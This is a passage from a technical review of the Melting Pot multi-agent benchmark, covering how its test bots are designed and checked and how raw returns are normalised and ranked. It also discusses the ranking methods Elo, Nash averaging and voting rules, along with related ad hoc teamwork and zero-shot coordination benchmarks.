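Other researchers tested agents with strangers in games where everyone wants the same outcome. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, called for agents that could join a team without any prior coordination, like a footballer joining a casual game in the park. To compare two such newcomers, they proposed this procedure:

1. Draw a task at random, and a team from a pool of possible teammates that can do the task to a minimum standard.
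2. Remove one member of the team at random.
3. Put the first newcomer in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second.
4. Repeat with new tasks and teams, and prefer the newcomer with the higher total.

This procedure is much like a Melting Pot scenario with a single focal player. The main differences are that its newcomers know the pool of possible teammates, though not which ones they will get, and share a goal with them. Because the goal is shared, the team's score is the natural measure, and nobody has to decide whose reward should count.

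*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) added partners that behave like people. The researchers built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks prepare and serve onion soup. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between humans, divided the recordings in two, and trained one imitation model on each half. Agents could practise with the first model, but the researchers kept the second for the test.

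Agents trained by self-play scored very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the held-out model. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because the model was a weaker cook than the agents' usual partners. To measure that part, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the held-out model and used its score as a "gold standard". The self-play agents fell well short of this score, so the model's weakness did not account for the whole drop. An agent that had trained with the first human model came closer to the gold standard. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

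Melting Pot adopted a device similar to the gold standard, training some reference agents directly on its test scenarios.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studied partners who have never met and have no time to learn about each other. In its simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine because it gives more points, but separately trained agents have no way to agree on which. Two players who each pick one of the nine at random score 0.11 on average. They would do far better if both chose the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

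Hu and colleagues then tested agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the random seed and the network design, and paired them with one another in cross-play. Agents trained by an existing self-play method scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 in cross-play. In other-play, the new method, each agent trains with partners for whom the card colours have been shuffled, so it can't rely on a private code based on particular colours. Agents trained this way scored almost the same with their training partners, 23.93, but 15.32 in cross-play. An additional training task raised their cross-play score to 22.07.

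Lanctot and colleagues had already used the same comparison as cross-play in 2017. Hu and colleagues describe cross-play as a convenient proxy for playing with humans, but their own results show that partners trained by the same method can be much easier to work with than people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot, although that self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

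*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) reports that cross-play has remained the usual score in this field and that the use of models that imitate human players is growing. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still reports both kinds of test on the five original *Overcooked* kitchens. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the players are programs that coding agents write for Hanabi. Each coding agent is instructed to aim for a high score with independently written partners that follow the same published conventions, and to use self-play only to check basic competence.

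### What the new score gave up

Melting Pot extended tests with unfamiliar co-players to games in which the players want different things. Its main score is a single number, although Perolat, Leibo and colleagues had argued four years earlier that no single number is adequate for such games. In the Melting Pot paper, Leibo and colleagues accepted that anyone considering agents for practical use would also have to look at other measures.

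The focal per-capita return does not measure whether the focal players share their rewards fairly, preserve the resource they depend on, or harm others, all of which the earlier measures recorded or could have recorded. Overharvesting usually lowers the score in *Commons Harvest*, but a low score may also result from the bots stripping the orchard or the focal players being slow to find the apples. The sustainability measure would help distinguish these cases, since rewards come early when agents strip the orchard and late when they take a long time to find the apples.

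In 2021, Leibo and colleagues kept two secondary measures, both about the bots. One is the bots' mean reward, which could stand in for the effect that trained agents might have on people around them. In the worked example, it would have exposed population B's exploitation of the unconditional cooperators. The other measure is the equality of the bots' rewards, which they adapted from Perolat and colleagues. With b bots, it is

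$$Q(\mathbf{r}) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} \left|r_i^+ - r_j^+\right|}{2b\sum_{i=1}^{b} r_i^+}$$

where $r_i^+$ is the reward of bot i, or zero if that reward is negative. A bot that loses ten points therefore counts the same as one that earns nothing, so the measure can miss some kinds of harm. Leibo and colleagues state that Q is 0 when only one bot earns anything, but their formula gives 1/b, which for six bots is about 0.17.

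They reported both measures for the agents in their first experiments. They omitted zero-sum games, where the focal players can gain only at the bots' expense, and resident-mode scenarios, which have too few bots for reliable averages. The second omission is unfortunate, because harm to outsiders would be a particular concern when a large focal group surrounds a few of them.

The experiments included prosocial variants, which are agents trained on the group's average reward instead of their own. On average, the bots received more reward alongside these variants than alongside the ordinary versions of the same agents, as one would expect, since training had rewarded the variants for other players' success. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial variants were poor partners because they had not learned to do their part. This may be because an agent that shares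 everyone's reward receives reward even when it contributes nothing.

The prosocial variants usually did not make the bots' rewards less equal either. The exception was *Chicken in the Matrix*, a game in which two defectors who meet do worst and a defector who meets a cooperator does best. In this game, the bots' mean reward rose greatly while equality fell slightly. Leibo and colleagues think the prosocial agents gave the bots more cooperators to exploit, but not enough for every bot to find one.

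Equality can fall even when no one is worse off. If four bots go from earning 1 point each to earning 4, 4, 1 and 1, equality drops from 1 to 0.7. The two secondary measures are therefore more informative together than either is alone, but they don't cover fairness among the focal players or the state of the resource. Agapiou and colleagues proposed the same two measures for version 2.0.

### What was new in 2021

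Most parts of the protocol have clear forerunners. Axelrod had scored each strategy by its own earnings with unfamiliar co-players, Stone and colleagues had placed newcomers in existing teams, and Carroll and colleagues had tested agents with a partner held out of training. Several of the games, including *Clean Up*, *Commons Harvest* and *Collaborative Cooking*, were also adapted from earlier work. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge these precedents and add that developers of agents for competitive games such as StarCraft II had already used held-out opponents to measure generalization. They claim only that Melting Pot covers a wider range of interactions and focuses more explicitly on being a benchmark for generalization.

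That claim seems fair, but it leaves out Melting Pot's treatment of the group, which may be its most original part. Axelrod, Stone, Carroll and Hu all tested one newcomer at a time. Melting Pot draws several players from the population under test and varies their number, so it tests the same population both as a majority and as a minority.

The other substantial change was to make the strangers a fixed, reusable test set, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning to produce them. Researchers in different laboratories can now run their agents against the same bots, which Axelrod's contestants could not do. But Melting Pot lost the independence of Axelrod's field, whose programs came from many people with their own ideas about how to play. The team that designed Melting Pot's games and score also made the bots in its first release.

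## How the unseen bots are designed, trained and checked

Most of Melting Pot's bots are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, like the agents they meet in the test, but often with different rewards. To build each bot, Leibo and colleagues specify a behaviour, train a network to produce it, and check the result.

### Rewards for the behaviour the designer wants

A designer first decides how the bot should behave, such as spending its time cleaning the river in *Clean Up*. The game's own rewards would not produce this bot, because the game rewards only eating apples. The game software also registers events, such as a player eating an apple or hitting another player with a beam, and can take into account who was involved and where. The designer can attach a reward to any such event. These rewards are much easier to learn from than the game's ordinary ones, which the focal agents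 must use.

In *Capture the Flag*, two teams try to bring each other's flag back to their own base. The bots earned 1 point for hitting an opponent, 2 for hitting an opponent carrying the flag, 3 for returning a dropped flag, 5 for picking up the other team's flag and 25 for capturing it. They lost 25 if the other team made a capture. For version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues penalised some *Commons Harvest* bots for firing the beam. These "pacifist" bots never fire, but they still overharvest.

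Designers can also keep a bot's rewards the same and change the players it trains with. In the first release, the prisoner's dilemma game has "gullible" bots, which trained on the ordinary rewards alongside bots that mostly cooperated or mostly defected. The gullible bots learned to approach players they had seen collecting tokens for cooperation. For several cooking games, Agapiou and colleagues used the same bots from two points in their training, as skilled chefs and semi-skilled apprentices. Another bot used in cooking games never moves.

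Bots for *Commons Harvest: Partnership* were harder to train. Leibo and colleagues knew from preliminary work that current agents had great difficulty learning to guard a room together and leave enough apples for each other. They needed bots that would make good partners without having learned to trust anyone, so they laid invisible tiles down the middle of each room and penalised the bots for crossing them. The bots learned not to cross, so each one stayed in its own half, guarded its own entrance and harvested sustainably.

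This is a clever way to test for an ability that nobody yet knows how to train. It is also easier than real partnership, because the focal agent's partner never strays, while a person might wander across, take a few apples and come back.

The bots also have to cope with unfamiliar players, since they will meet focal agents that didn't exist during their training. Leibo and colleagues therefore train them with some companions likely to resemble focal agents. In the rock-paper-scissors game, bots that specialise in one of the three moves train alongside "free" bots that receive the game's ordinary rewards. The free bots typically don't appear in the final scenarios.

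For quality control, each candidate bot plays 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, usually some that trained with it and some that did not. The designers reject it if it fails to do what its training rewarded, for example if a bot trained to clean doesn't clean. But 30 episodes with other bots can't show how it will behave with every agent that someone may later submit, and a bot that stops behaving as intended with unfamiliar agents would distort the focal players' score.

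The check also covers individual bots, not the finished scenario. According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, one *Clean Up* scenario from the 2023 competition used the wrong bot, and one *Territory: Rooms* scenario duplicated another, so a plain average over scenarios counted that situation twice. Version 2.4.0 fixed both mistakes.

### Steering a network with a script

It is hard to write a single reward for behaviours that depend on what other players are doing. For these, Leibo and colleagues use a "puppet", which combines a trained network with a short hand-written program. The network can pursue several simple goals, and the program selects which one it pursues at any given time.

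Along with the usual pixels, the network receives the current goal, which it converts into a list of numbers, e. It computes several policies at once and blends them:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z \alpha_z\, \pi_z(a \mid x), \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(e)$$

Here x is what the bot has observed, a is a possible action, and $\pi_z(a \mid x)$ is the probability that policy z gives to that action. Softmax turns the numbers in e into positive weights $\alpha_z$ that add up to 1. A new goal changes e, which changes the weights and therefore the behaviour. The network learns which blend of policies suits each goal. During training, the goal switches at random intervals and the network earns a reward for following the current goal, so it learns to change its behaviour in the middle of an episode.

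The program consists of rules of the form "if this event happens, switch to that behaviour". For example, one *Clean Up* bot's rule is, in effect, to clean the river if enough other players are cleaning it and to eat apples otherwise.

Even this simple rule can make cooperation difficult for the focal players. In one scenario from the first release, six of them join one bot that cleans as long as at least two others do. Two cleaners are usually the most efficient number, but when two focal players go to the river, the bot joins them, making three. If one focal player then sensibly returns to the orchard, only one other cleaner is left, so the bot leaves too. The remaining player can't clean fast enough alone. Leibo and colleagues conclude that the focal players should accept three cleaners as the least bad arrangement.

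Version 2.0 has bots that wait for two other players to clean before they do, "suspicious" ones that wait for three, and a "nice" one that cleans for at least the first 200 steps of every episode, whatever happens. Another kind ignores the other players and alternates between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating. The written descriptions of these bots are not always reliable. In one scenario, two focal players join five suspicious bots, and Agapiou and colleagues state that the focal players can get them to clean by cleaning once "with at least three individuals", which two players can't do.

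### The bots of the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma has the most systematic collection of bots. Version 2.0 includes two-player and eight-player forms of the game. Each of the ten two-player scenarios pairs one focal player with one bot. The last column gives the reply that Agapiou and colleagues consider best or recommend.

| Scenario | The bot's behaviour | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
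| 0 | Either always cooperates or always defects | Always defect |
| 1 | Always cooperates | Always defect |
| 2 | Always defects | Always defect |
| 3 | Cooperates until the focal player defects once, then defects for the rest of the episode | Cooperate |
| 4 | The same, but after two defections | Cooperate |
| 5 | Plays tit-for-tat | Cooperate |
| 6 | Plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects without cause | Cooperate and forgive |
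| 7 | Cooperates for a while, then switches to defection | Cooperate, then defect when the bot does |
| 8 | Defects until the focal player punishes it, then plays tit-for-tat | Defect until the bot cooperates, then cooperate |
| 9 | The same, but with occasional defections after the switch | The same, and forgive |

The eight-player form has six scenarios:

| Scenario | Focal players | Bots | The bots' behaviour |
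|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | Always cooperate |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | Always cooperates |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | Always defect |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | Cooperate until someone defects against them once, then always defect |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | The same, but after two defections |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | The same, but after one, two or three defections, depending on the bot |

The replies in the first table would be easy to choose if the focal player could identify the bot it was facing. But it can tell the bots in scenarios 3 and 4 apart only by risking a defection, which ends cooperation with the bot in scenario 3 and does no harm with the one in scenario 4. In the eight-player form, a visitor that meets seven cooperators does get a clue, because they soon use up the cooperation tokens, but this also leaves few for the visitor.

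The retaliating bots in the eight-player game never forgive, but some bots in other games do. In *Coins*, a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. A generous bot retaliates if the focal player takes three such coins within 150 steps, and it stops after another 150 steps. A harsh bot retaliates for 100 steps after just one such coin. When "strong" reciprocators retaliate, they first go after the focal player's coins, even if this hurts their own score, and then switch to ordinary defection.

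### How well the bots stand in for other players

The focal agents have never trained with the bots, but there are several reasons to doubt that the bots resemble the people or programs the agents might meet outside the test.

The designers can include only behaviour they have thought of. In the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, for instance, none of the bots punishes only the player who defected, although that would be an obvious response for a person. An agent can therefore get a high score in this game without ever facing a co-player that retaliates against it in particular.

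The bots don't learn, so a trick that works on one of them will keep working throughout the test, whereas people would probably catch on. But their simple, fixed behaviour makes failures easier to interpret. For example, an agent that does well with the bot that tolerates one defection, but badly with the bot that tolerates none, has probably defected once.

Publishing the bots creates another problem, because anyone can download them and train agents against them. Under Google DeepMind's instructions for extending the suite, contributors supply each bot as a saved model, or as a puppet with its script, and list it by name in the scenario. Agapiou and colleagues call training against the test bots cheating, but only developers' honesty prevents it. It takes no special skill, since the researchers did it themselves to produce their exploiters, agents used to estimate the best attainable score.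 Even developers who respect the rule can read what each bot does and design their agents accordingly. The competition's organisers kept their new bots hidden from the entrants, but those bots have been public since June 2024.

An average over scenarios also depends on how often the designers used each type of bot. Four of the ten two-player scenarios above involve some form of tit-for-tat. Only scenario 2 and some episodes of scenario 0 involve a bot that defects throughout. Neither Leibo and colleagues nor Agapiou and colleagues derives these proportions from data on how people or programs behave. The average summarises performance with this set of bots, and it may be a poor estimate of how the agents would do with other unfamiliar co-players.

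Leibo and colleagues expected the suite to expand beyond its first bots. They argued that new scenarios are easy to make and that any researcher can contribute them. They also expected better learning methods to produce better bots, so that the test would improve along with the agents. Contributors may train a bot however they like, and defining a scenario takes only a few lines of code that name the game, the bots and the number of players of each kind.

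The public suite gained new bots after 2022, but the additions soon stopped. Version 2.1 added the game *Hidden Agenda* with its own scenarios, and version 2.3 added the competition's scenarios and bots. Version 2.4.0, which Ecosyste.ms dates to December 2024, added no bots, and the release notes list no later version. The prediction that the bots would get better has less support. Trivedi and colleagues report that the competition's bots either already existed or were made by the same process, so the most recent additions still rely on the methods of the original papers.

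### Choosing test partners by measurement

Researchers who study games with a shared goal have tried to rely less on designers' judgement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, generate a large number of candidate partners automatically and then choose among them by calculation. Their candidates, like Melting Pot's bots, learn from rewards for game events, but the computer picks the rewards at random. Each candidate trains on the reward

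$$r_w = r + w_1\varphi_1 + \dots + w_m\varphi_m$$

where r is the game's ordinary reward, $\varphi_j$ indicates whether event j has just happened, and $w_j$ is a random weight. Limits on the size of the weights, and on how many can differ from zero, rule out bizarre behaviour. The other players receive only r and learn at the same time. Each candidate therefore comes with an approximate best response, which is an agent that has learned to do as well as possible with that partner.

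Wang and colleagues choose a varied set of partners by comparing the best responses to the candidate partners instead of the candidates themselves. Two partners with different habits may have the same best response, and then the second adds little to the test. They describe each best response i by a list $\theta_i$ of how often each event happens when it plays, and compute the similarity of every pair as $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$. They look for a set of partners for which the determinant of the matrix K is large. With only two best responses, and lists scaled to length 1, the determinant is $1 - (\theta_1 \cdot \theta_2)^2$, which is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no events in common.

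This criterion could discard too many bots if applied to Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma. Always defecting is the best response both to a bot that always cooperates and to one that always defects, so one of them would look redundant. But an agent doesn't know which of them it has met. The cooperator gives it a chance to exploit a harmless partner, while the defector tests whether it can protect itself. This difference matters less in the games that *ZSC-Eval* covers, where nobody gains by exploiting a partner.

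Wang and colleagues also add earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners. They score an agent by dividing its return with a partner by the return of that partner's best response, so that an agent isn't penalized for having a weak partner. By this measure, the agents they tested did worse with the more skilled partners, so a set of mostly weak partners would have inflated their scores. A designer still has to list the events, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a list is hard to make complete.

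More recent benchmarks measure other properties of the test partners. *ROTATE* (2025) pairs every partner with every partner's best response, and drops a partner if the others' best responses do about as well with it as its own does. *JaxAHT* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison but also checks whether the partners behave differently. Without this check, two very similar partners can look distinct, because a best response may be so brittle that it fails when its partner changes slightly.

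Melting Pot doesn't measure how unfamiliar its bots are to the agents under test. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) measures this as the proportion of game states in which two policies choose different actions. The proportion was consistently high between its hand-written test partners and the trained partners that the agents had learned from. The measure is imperfect, because two cooks who walk round opposite sides of a counter would choose different actions in many states without the agent needing to respond to them differently.

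*ConventionPlay* (2026) tests agents with some partners that each follow one fixed convention and others that can adapt to several conventions, but not all. An agent has to find out which conventions its partner can follow.

However the artificial partners are chosen, the important question is whether scores with them predict scores with anyone else. Wang and colleagues tested this by ranking five training methods by how well their agents did with human partners in two *Overcooked* kitchens, and comparing that ranking with the rankings from three sets of artificial partners. In the table, 1 means the same order as with humans, 0 means no relation, and −1 would mean the reverse order.

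| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| *ZSC-Eval*'s partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Models that imitate humans | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The sample is small, with only five methods tested in two kitchens. The figures are also inflated because one of the methods, plain self-play, came last with every kind of partner. Without it, *ZSC-Eval*'s partners still agree well with humans on the other four methods, at 0.8 and 1. But the figure for the self-play partners in Counter Circuit drops to −0.8. Testing with them ranks the humans' first choice last and the humans' last choice first, so a researcher who used only those partners would have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about which method to use with people.

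Melting Pot's own papers report no comparison of this kind, so it isn't known whether its rankings would hold with human co-players. Google DeepMind supplies scripts that let people play the games from a keyboard.

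## How raw returns become comparable scores and rankings

Every Melting Pot game awards points on its own scale. In one scenario of *King of the Hill*, a team game about holding an area of the map, mean returns in the first release ranged from −991 to 628, depending on the agents. In the two-player rock-paper-scissors game, they were all between −0.02 and 0.39. If a tester averaged the raw returns, the ranking would depend almost entirely on *King of the Hill*.

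### A scale from the worst result to the best

Leibo and colleagues therefore rescale the returns in each scenario to run from 0 to 1, a procedure called min-max normalisation. If R is a population's focal per-capita return, its performance score is

$$s = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns of any agents tested in that scenario. To give the scale sensible ends, they include two reference agents. One picks its actions at random and ignores what it sees. The other is the exploiter, which trains directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps.

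In one scenario of *Pure Coordination in the Matrix*, the random agent earned 0.2 and the exploiter 3.7. Agents trained with the A3C algorithm earned 2.7, so their score is (2.7 − 0.2) / (3.7 − 0.2) = 0.71.

The formula gives 0 to the lowest return and 1 to the highest, so the reference agents don't automatically get those scores. If the exploiter does badly, the best of the other agents gets a 1, however poorly it plays. Adding an agent to the comparison can also change the other agents' scores.

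The organisers of the 2023 competition avoided this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance. According to AIcrowd (2023), which hosted the competition, 0 and 1 stood for the worst and best of the version 2.0 baselines in each scenario, and entries could score outside this range. The organisers averaged the scores within each game, then across the four games. Because the ends are fixed, one team's score doesn't depend on who else enters, but a single scenario can have a large effect on the average. If the baselines' returns ranged from 10 to 12, an entry that returned 20 would score 5, as much as it would get for matching the best baseline in five scenarios.

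### When random play sets a misleading zero

Suppose a random agent earns −100 in some scenario, a mediocre agent earns 0 and the exploiter earns 20. The mediocre agent scores 100 / 120 = 0.83. If the random agent had earned −5 instead, the mediocre agent would score 5 / 25 = 0.20 for the same play.

Agapiou and colleagues report that in every scenario of *Coins*, the random agent's return was a large negative number, so all the trained agents appeared to do well. When the researchers examined the agents' behavior, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

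The rules of *Coins* show how this can happen. Suppose 100 coins appear, half in each player's colour. If both players grab every coin they can, each collects 50 coins for a point apiece but loses 2 points for each of the 25 coins of its colour that the other takes, so both finish on zero. If both take only their own colour, each finishes on 50. A player who picks up nothing while a greedy partner takes everything finishes on −100, and a random agent may not do much better than that. On a scale that starts near −100, the zero from mutual defection looks like a respectable result.

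A random agent can also do too well. In scenario 0 of the cooking games in version 2.0, it did better than any other agent. The players share the reward for each dish, and the bots are competent cooks. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the random agent succeeded by "staying out of the way", while the trained agents interfered.

The raw returns from 2021 show a milder form of the same problem. In one scenario of *Collaborative Cooking: Passable*, the random agent earned 247.8 and the exploiter 268.0, while agents trained with V-MPO, a newer algorithm than A3C, earned only 161.5. V-MPO's return therefore becomes the zero point, and the random agent scores 0.81. That score is not a sign of skill, because the random agent ignores what it observes.

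### Why the exploiter is often a poor upper bound

Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios, out of more than 250, in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent. They warn that the trained agents' scores look artificially high in such cases. Five of the 16 belong to a rock-paper-scissors game, for which they used another algorithm to train a replacement that did well. The other 11 are spread over cooking, paintball, predator-prey, territory, harvesting and river-cleaning games.

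Leibo and colleagues encountered the problem in 2021 and gave two explanations. One is that in competitive games, the bots may be too strong to learn from. An exploiter starts with no skill and faces experts from its first episode, whereas agents in self-play face opponents that improve at the same pace. In the *King of the Hill* scenario mentioned above, the exploiter's return of −991.1 was slightly worse than the random agent's. V-MPO earned 627.8 and so received a score of 1, which shows only that it was the best agent tested.

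In games that require cooperation, exploiters fail because they are selfish. Each one trains on its own return, so when several fill the focal places in a scenario, they face the same social dilemma as any other group, even after practising with the bots. In one *Clean Up* scenario, the exploiters earned nothing, while prosocial V-MPO agents, which had trained on their group's average reward, earned 28.4. In a scenario of *Commons Harvest: Open*, the exploiters earned 16.1, compared with 10.1 for the random agent and 24.5 for the prosocial V-MPO agents. On a scale where the random agent scores 0 and the prosocial agents score 1, the exploiters, which were supposed to provide an upper bound, score 0.42.

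Leibo and colleagues suggested that exploiters might give a better bound if they shared rewards within their group. This seems right, since they would then train on the focal players' mean return, which is what the test measures. The bound would still be an estimate, because sharing rewards makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions earned the reward. Agapiou and colleagues used selfish exploiters again in version 2.0.

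### What the average hides

In 2021, V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE, an algorithm designed for games with several agents, and then A3C. Leibo and colleagues note that all three did about equally well in mixed-motive games, and that V-MPO did better than the others in competitive ones. The overall ranking is a poor guide to any single scenario. A3C scored 0.06 to V-MPO's 1 in the *King of the Hill* scenario above, but 0.54 to V-MPO's 0.36 when one focal player visited seven unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma.

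The competition had the same difficulty. Trivedi and colleagues found that the top two teams had excelled in a few games and done badly in others. They concluded that ranking the entries within each game would have prevented such uneven teams from finishing at the top. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) presents the Concordia Contest, a later competition for language-model agents, whose organisers also had to decide how to rank entries across different situations.

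Trivedi and colleagues also checked the ranking with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. The teams kept the same order, though the gaps between them shrank. But they applied the method to episodes, so it limits the effect of a few extreme episodes but can't show whether a team's rank depends on one or two games.

*Beyond the high score* replaces the single number with a profile of abilities. It uses seven of the labels that describe what each competition scenario demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. For each entry, a statistical model estimates seven abilities, one for each demand, and a base chance of success. For each demand, the model takes the matching ability if the scenario has that demand and the base chance if it doesn't. It multiplies these seven values to predict the entry's score in the scenario,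 so one strong ability can't make up for a missing one.

Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions than some higher-scoring ones, which an average can't show. But the profiles depend on the quality of the labels. For several entries, the labels predicted the scores poorly, and some demands occurred in too few scenarios to tell the entries apart.

### Why the order of the algorithms changed

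In the 2022 results, A3C, renamed ACB, moved from last place to first. V-MPO came second and OPRE third. Agapiou and colleagues' main hypothesis is that the change was due to PopArt, a component that rescales the values an agent learns to predict.

Large differences in reward complicate learning as well as scoring. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) explains that when one system learns several tasks, those with larger returns have more influence on what it learns. Melting Pot's agents learn one game at a time, but their rewards can still grow by several orders of magnitude during training, and the researchers want to use the same settings for every game. Only V-MPO used PopArt in 2021, but all three algorithms used it by 2022. Agapiou and colleagues think it greatly helped ACB and had probably accounted for V-MPO's earlier lead.

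*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) offers some independent support for the second half of this. It reports that V-MPO agents trained with PopArt on a version of *Capture the Flag* consistently earned more than those trained without it. But the experiment didn't include A3C or ACB, so it can't show that PopArt helped ACB enough to overtake V-MPO.

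Agapiou and colleagues also trained on different hardware, had to readjust the algorithms' settings, more than tripled the number of scenarios, and trained each algorithm three times on each game instead of once. They suggest that OPRE may have fallen to last place because PopArt helped it less, the new scenarios were harder for it, or the new hardware affected it differently. They also gave OPRE only a crude average of what its many co-players were seeing. Isolating PopArt's effect would require running ACB with and without it on the same scenarios, and they report no such test. They also say that they did not tune the algorithms carefully and that the results are not a definitive verdict on any of them.

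### Elo ratings

Leibo and colleagues also reported Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess, and computed them separately for the competitive games and for the rest. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, by more if the result was unexpected. The predicted probability that player i beats player j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

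A lead of 400 points therefore means a predicted 91% chance of winning. To apply this to a set of tasks, a tester can count one agent as beating another whenever it scores higher on the same task. A win by 0.1 then counts the same as a win by 1,000, so the games' different scales no longer matter.

Elo can't represent cycles, as Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). It gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating, so it predicts that each has an even chance against the others. They found a real cycle among three Go programs, two versions of AlphaGo and a program called Zen. The first version of AlphaGo beat the second 70% of the time, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

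An agent's Elo rating can also rise if someone adds many copies of an opponent it beats. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) reports that Elo may rank an agent first even when a different agent wins every head-to-head comparison.

### Nash averaging and voting

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which weights the tasks by solving a two-player game. One player chooses a mixture of agents to maximize the score, and the other chooses a mixture of tasks to minimize it. The task mixture at equilibrium supplies the weights, and each agent's rating is its weighted average score. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Adding a copy of a task doesn't change the ratings, because the copy and the original split the original's weight. Nash averaging would therefore have kept the duplicated *Territory: Rooms*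 scenario in the competition from counting twice.

Nash averaging still needs comparable scores, so it doesn't replace min-max rescaling. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, tried it on eight agents and 54 Atari games. With raw scores, it would have put all the weight on a skiing game whose scores are large negative numbers. With rescaled scores, only four of the 54 games received any weight. When they added a random agent and human scores, the weight moved to a different set of four games, only one of which was in the first set. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to disagree with its weights.

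Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Scores then don't have to be comparable between tasks, and centuries of research on elections show what each voting rule guarantees. Some rules always elect any agent that beats each of the others on a majority of tasks. Others guarantee that if two separate sets of tasks elect the same agent, the combined set elects it too. No deterministic rule can do both. They favour maximal lotteries, which do both by giving each agent a probability of being chosen instead of electing a single winner. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of this rule that works with the sizes of scores as well as with votes.

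Lanctot and colleagues tested voting rules on *Diplomacy*, a mixed-motive game. They ranked players using about 28,000 seven-player games between people, then predicted the results of 3,000 others. Copeland's rule, which ranks players by their head-to-head comparisons, made fewer errors than Elo, but Borda's rule, which gives points for each place in the ranking, made more.

The earlier worked example shows how far these methods can disagree. It compared cooperators (A), defectors (B) and conditional cooperators (G) in three scenarios.

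| Method | G | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 2.80 | 2.71 | 2.26 |
| Mean of min-max scores | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Elo rating, centred on zero | 81 | 0 | −81 |
| Nash averaging of returns | 2.40 | 2.14 | 1.00 |
| Nash averaging of min-max scores | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Opponents beaten on more scenarios than not | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Elo puts A halfway between G and B, although A's mean return is much closer to G's, because Elo ignores the size of each win. Nash averaging of the raw returns puts all its weight on the scenario with defecting bots, where returns are lowest. Once the returns are rescaled, it gives half the weight to the scenario with unconditional cooperators, the only one where B outscores G, and splits the rest between the other two scenarios, and B ties for first place.

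For Melting Pot, voting would remove the need for exploiters and random agents, along with the distortions they cause. It would not correct for similar scenarios, so the four tit-for-tat scenarios in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, for example, would count as four votes unless the tester gave them less weight. A vote also always produces a winner or a tie, even when all the agents have failed. In *Coins*, it would have identified the best of several agents without showing that none of them cooperated.

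## What unfamiliar co-players showed about the first agents tested

The first agents tested were trained with the learning algorithms A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. All three use a network that processes what the agent sees and keeps information from earlier in the episode. OPRE's network also chooses among 16 sub-policies, and in training it uses the other players' observations. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm once on each game, for a billion steps per agent, with settings from the algorithms' original papers. They also trained prosocial variants, in which agents shared the group's rewards.

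For version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues adjusted the settings on a few games without looking at the test scores. Both teams found that selfish agents did better overall than prosocial ones, with some large exceptions. The returns below are from 2021 and come from a single run per game, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Prosocial agents among bots

In *Stag Hunt in the Matrix*, players collect tokens for "stag" or "hare" and then confront one another. Two stag players get 4 points each. A hare player always gets 2, and a stag player who meets a hare player gets nothing. In *Bach or Stravinsky in the Matrix*, two players score only if they choose the same composer. The composer they choose determines which player gets 3 points and which gets 2.

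| | Stag Hunt: self-play | Visiting stag bots | Visiting hare bots | Bach or Stravinsky: self-play | Visiting Bach bots | Visiting Stravinsky bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 29.8 | 34.2 | 28.6 | 10.8 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
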